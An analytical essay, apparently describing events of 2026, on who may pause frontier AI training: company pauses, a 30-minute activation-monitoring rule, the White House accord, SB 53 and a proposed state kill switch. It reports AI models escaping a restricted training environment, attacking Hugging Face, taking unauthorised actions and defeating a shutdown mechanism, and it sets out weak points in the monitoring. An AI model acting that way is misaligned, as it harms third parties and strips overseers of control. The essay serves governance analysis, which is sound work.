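| Condition for restarting | A separate safety check of each type of work | The new security controls and, for the largest run, more evidence that the model behaves as intended | Confidence that OpenAI has "additional safeguards" |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI did not give the dates of the two-week pause. Condon counts the July and August measures as a single halt that began in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on customer products and other parts of the company's research continued.

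OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, even though its tests had not shown this. A rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed the work to continue under the old controls.

However, OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. The statement does not make clear whether a model that might be Critical triggers the halt rule, or whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied with the rule depends on both points, and an independent board would have had to settle them in writing. On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company planned to rewrite the framework.

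In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI said the framework needed to change, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. The announcement linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI was therefore still working out what its highest category required when it first had to apply that category.

Neither August statement identifies who decided on the pauses, or mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to leadership, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the action publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group asked for a longer pause, a shorter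 one or none. IANS and Condon likewise attribute the September decision only to the company.

Accounts of what triggered the September pause also differ. Condon reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause, in its incident report, to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. It also reports that the shutdown mechanism failed. The wider pause came five days after the escape, though OpenAI may have stopped the run itself much sooner.

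A written procedure should require regular drills in which staff stop a real training run, with a second method ready in case the first fails.

OpenAI set no date for resuming, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), and released a new model rated critical for cybersecurity four days after the pause began. A halt to training does not prevent the release of a model that has finished training, but a reader who saw only the word "pause" could easily have expected releases to stop too. The condition for restarting, that OpenAI be "confident", was also vague. Nobody outside the company could check it, as they could a condition such as "no unauthorised connection in 1,000 simulated attacks".

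Staff can sometimes stop a release without a formal veto. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The researchers could not have forced the delay if management had refused.

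### The 30-minute rule

The most precise stopping rule OpenAI published in 2026 concerns individual runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

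This is a provisional hold with the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the teams are in doubt, the run is paused, so they cannot keep it going just by failing to reach a conclusion. The main weakness is that even if everyone meets the deadlines, a model could act for up to an hour before anyone stops it, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers. For the most serious alerts, a drafter could have the system pause the run automatically while people investigate.

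The August statement also does not specify whether one team can order the pause or all three must agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that each team independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real emergency. If any one of them can pause the run, the chance of a pause is 99 percent (1 − 0.2^3), but if all three must agree, it is 51 percent (0.8^3). The research team may also be reluctant to interrupt its own work. A written rule should let the safety or security team act alone and specify who can restart the run.

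OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools, in models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin reports that the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident had no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

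### Anthropic's pause

In mid-August Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI. Axios reports that the company saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, but at the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

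These positions do not necessarily conflict, since a company can pause even when its policy does not require it. But the episode shows that outsiders can predict little from a written policy if management can go beyond it at its discretion. Where the policy is vague, the same discretion would presumably let management do less than outsiders expect.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave safeguard and security tasks to the researchers who normally handle the first stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job.

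This is a better condition than confidence because the company had to decide in advance what each team must finish. It also gives teams a strong reason to do the security work quickly, and perhaps to declare it finished too soon, so someone with no stake in the delayed products should confirm that a team has met its criteria.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI's second pause began, six companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term he has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the leaders who signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and release frontier models:

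1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

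The original text had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on a timetable with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to convene its independent board committee to review compliance.

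Companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before the due date for the standards, which the auditor will presumably check. This could help if the auditor identifies weak standards, but an auditor who helps write them will later be judging partly their own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could also choose a lenient auditor, much as GAO's undercover investigators chose IRBs that asked for little paperwork.

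None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives anyone explicit power to stop a training run or release. The fourth could come close, because directors normally have authority over executives. A committee that must "ensure" the company fixes a problem could therefore order it to hold a model back until the problem is fixed. A company could turn this into a real veto by stating in the committee's charter that the committee may stop any training run or release, and that executives may not restart it without the committee's vote.

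The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Stan reports that the pledges remained voluntary after the December meeting. A company that missed a deadline would risk damaging its relations with the White House and getting some bad publicity.

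### Duties under California and European rules

California's SB 53 has more legal force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves AI companies to design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model and what internal governance they use to carry out their own rules.

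A company can comply with SB 53 by describing a purely advisory committee. But the law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties if they do not. If a company wrote a binding veto into its framework, the state would have a way to enforce it. Management could still remove the veto later, but it would have to publish and justify the change. This addresses the problem that directors can quietly rewrite an internal board's charter.

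The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is more specific about who does what. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking serious risks. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, and the code does not require a separate body with power to refuse.

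In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both sets of rules, including on incident response, security and advice from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The split may matter for enforcing OpenAI's promises, because California might treat only the newer document as the published framework that SB 53 requires.

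### A government power to stop AI systems

In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that California let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Officials could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the panel also wanted independent auditors to test models and set safety standards. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had convened the panel after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, presented its recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation.

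This would be a backstop for a company's own decisions. Officials would not review every training run in advance, so harmless projects would face little delay. Refusal is hard to define, because a company that says it is investigating has not refused, even though its system may still be attacking other computers. The law could solve this by setting a short deadline, such as one hour after an official demand, and treating silence as refusal. Officials would also need their own technical staff to check whether the shutdown had worked, or they would have to rely on the company's account.

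In June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend the use of its Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns, and later eased the restrictions, DW reports. When the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for similar reasons, the company agreed but objected to making such a process permanent. Trump has shown no interest in using such interventions for a general slowdown. In September, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

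### Should management have the final decision?

The companies' best argument for keeping control over pauses is that OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 without a binding order, and accepted the costs. OpenAI said its new security measures had been very expensive and had delayed its research. Forlini reports that, according to experts who spoke to Fortune, the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

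Speed is another reason to give management the power to stop research, since a board of outsiders may need days to meet. It is a weaker reason to let management lift a stop, because resuming a few days late mainly costs money.

Managers also know more about their systems than outsiders do. SB 53 relies on AI companies partly because they have much of the relevant technical expertise. An outside board that did not understand the tests might veto safe work or accept a misleading report. But OpenAI's experts underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, so knowing a system well does not guarantee good judgement about it. Outsiders with enough expertise are also scarce, and companies often hire them. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

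Confidentiality is another concern, because a board needs to see unreleased models, security weaknesses and plans that competitors would like to have. Companies have found ways to share at least some of this, as Anthropic did with METR. In November OpenAI began a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, with a cooling-off period to discourage assessors from moving too easily between their organisations and OpenAI. Secrecy is therefore a reason to choose board members carefully and control what they take away, but not a reason to deny them a vote.

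The hardest objection for critics to answer is that a company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, and that a binding veto could make it stop more often. DW quotes OpenAI's complaint that government control over access "keeps the best tools" from people who need them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's proposal that all developers adopt the same thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before going further. Each company would then lose less ground to rivals when it paused. But the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it, and someone would still have to decide whether a company had passed.

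Critics point out that the people who decide on pauses have a strong interest in the outcome. Axios noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, and a long pause could affect what investors were willing to pay. Newsom accused Trump of leaving regulation "up to the companies themselves". Neither point proves that executives decided badly in 2026. The publicly known pauses are also a poor sample, because a company has little reason to announce that its reviewers asked for a pause and management refused.

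Management also controls the staff who provide the warnings. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders could not tell from the framework whether the team that assesses catastrophic risks still existed in the same form. An independent board could require advance notice of such changes and ask who would take over the work.

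Members of an independent body with a veto could be wrong, slow or hostile to the company, and they would not suffer the consequences of stopping a run by mistake. No AI developer has given such a body a veto over its training runs for long enough to show how often these problems would occur. The nearest precedents are IRBs, which have a legal mandate and mostly review much slower work, and advisory boards such as Axon's, which had no veto.

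One way to limit these risks is to give the board authority only over restarts. Under that rule, executives could still have halted training within hours in September, but they would have had to tell the board what the "additional safeguards" were and win its vote before training resumed. The rule would not help if management failed to stop training, so the company would also need automatic triggers that executives could not switch off.
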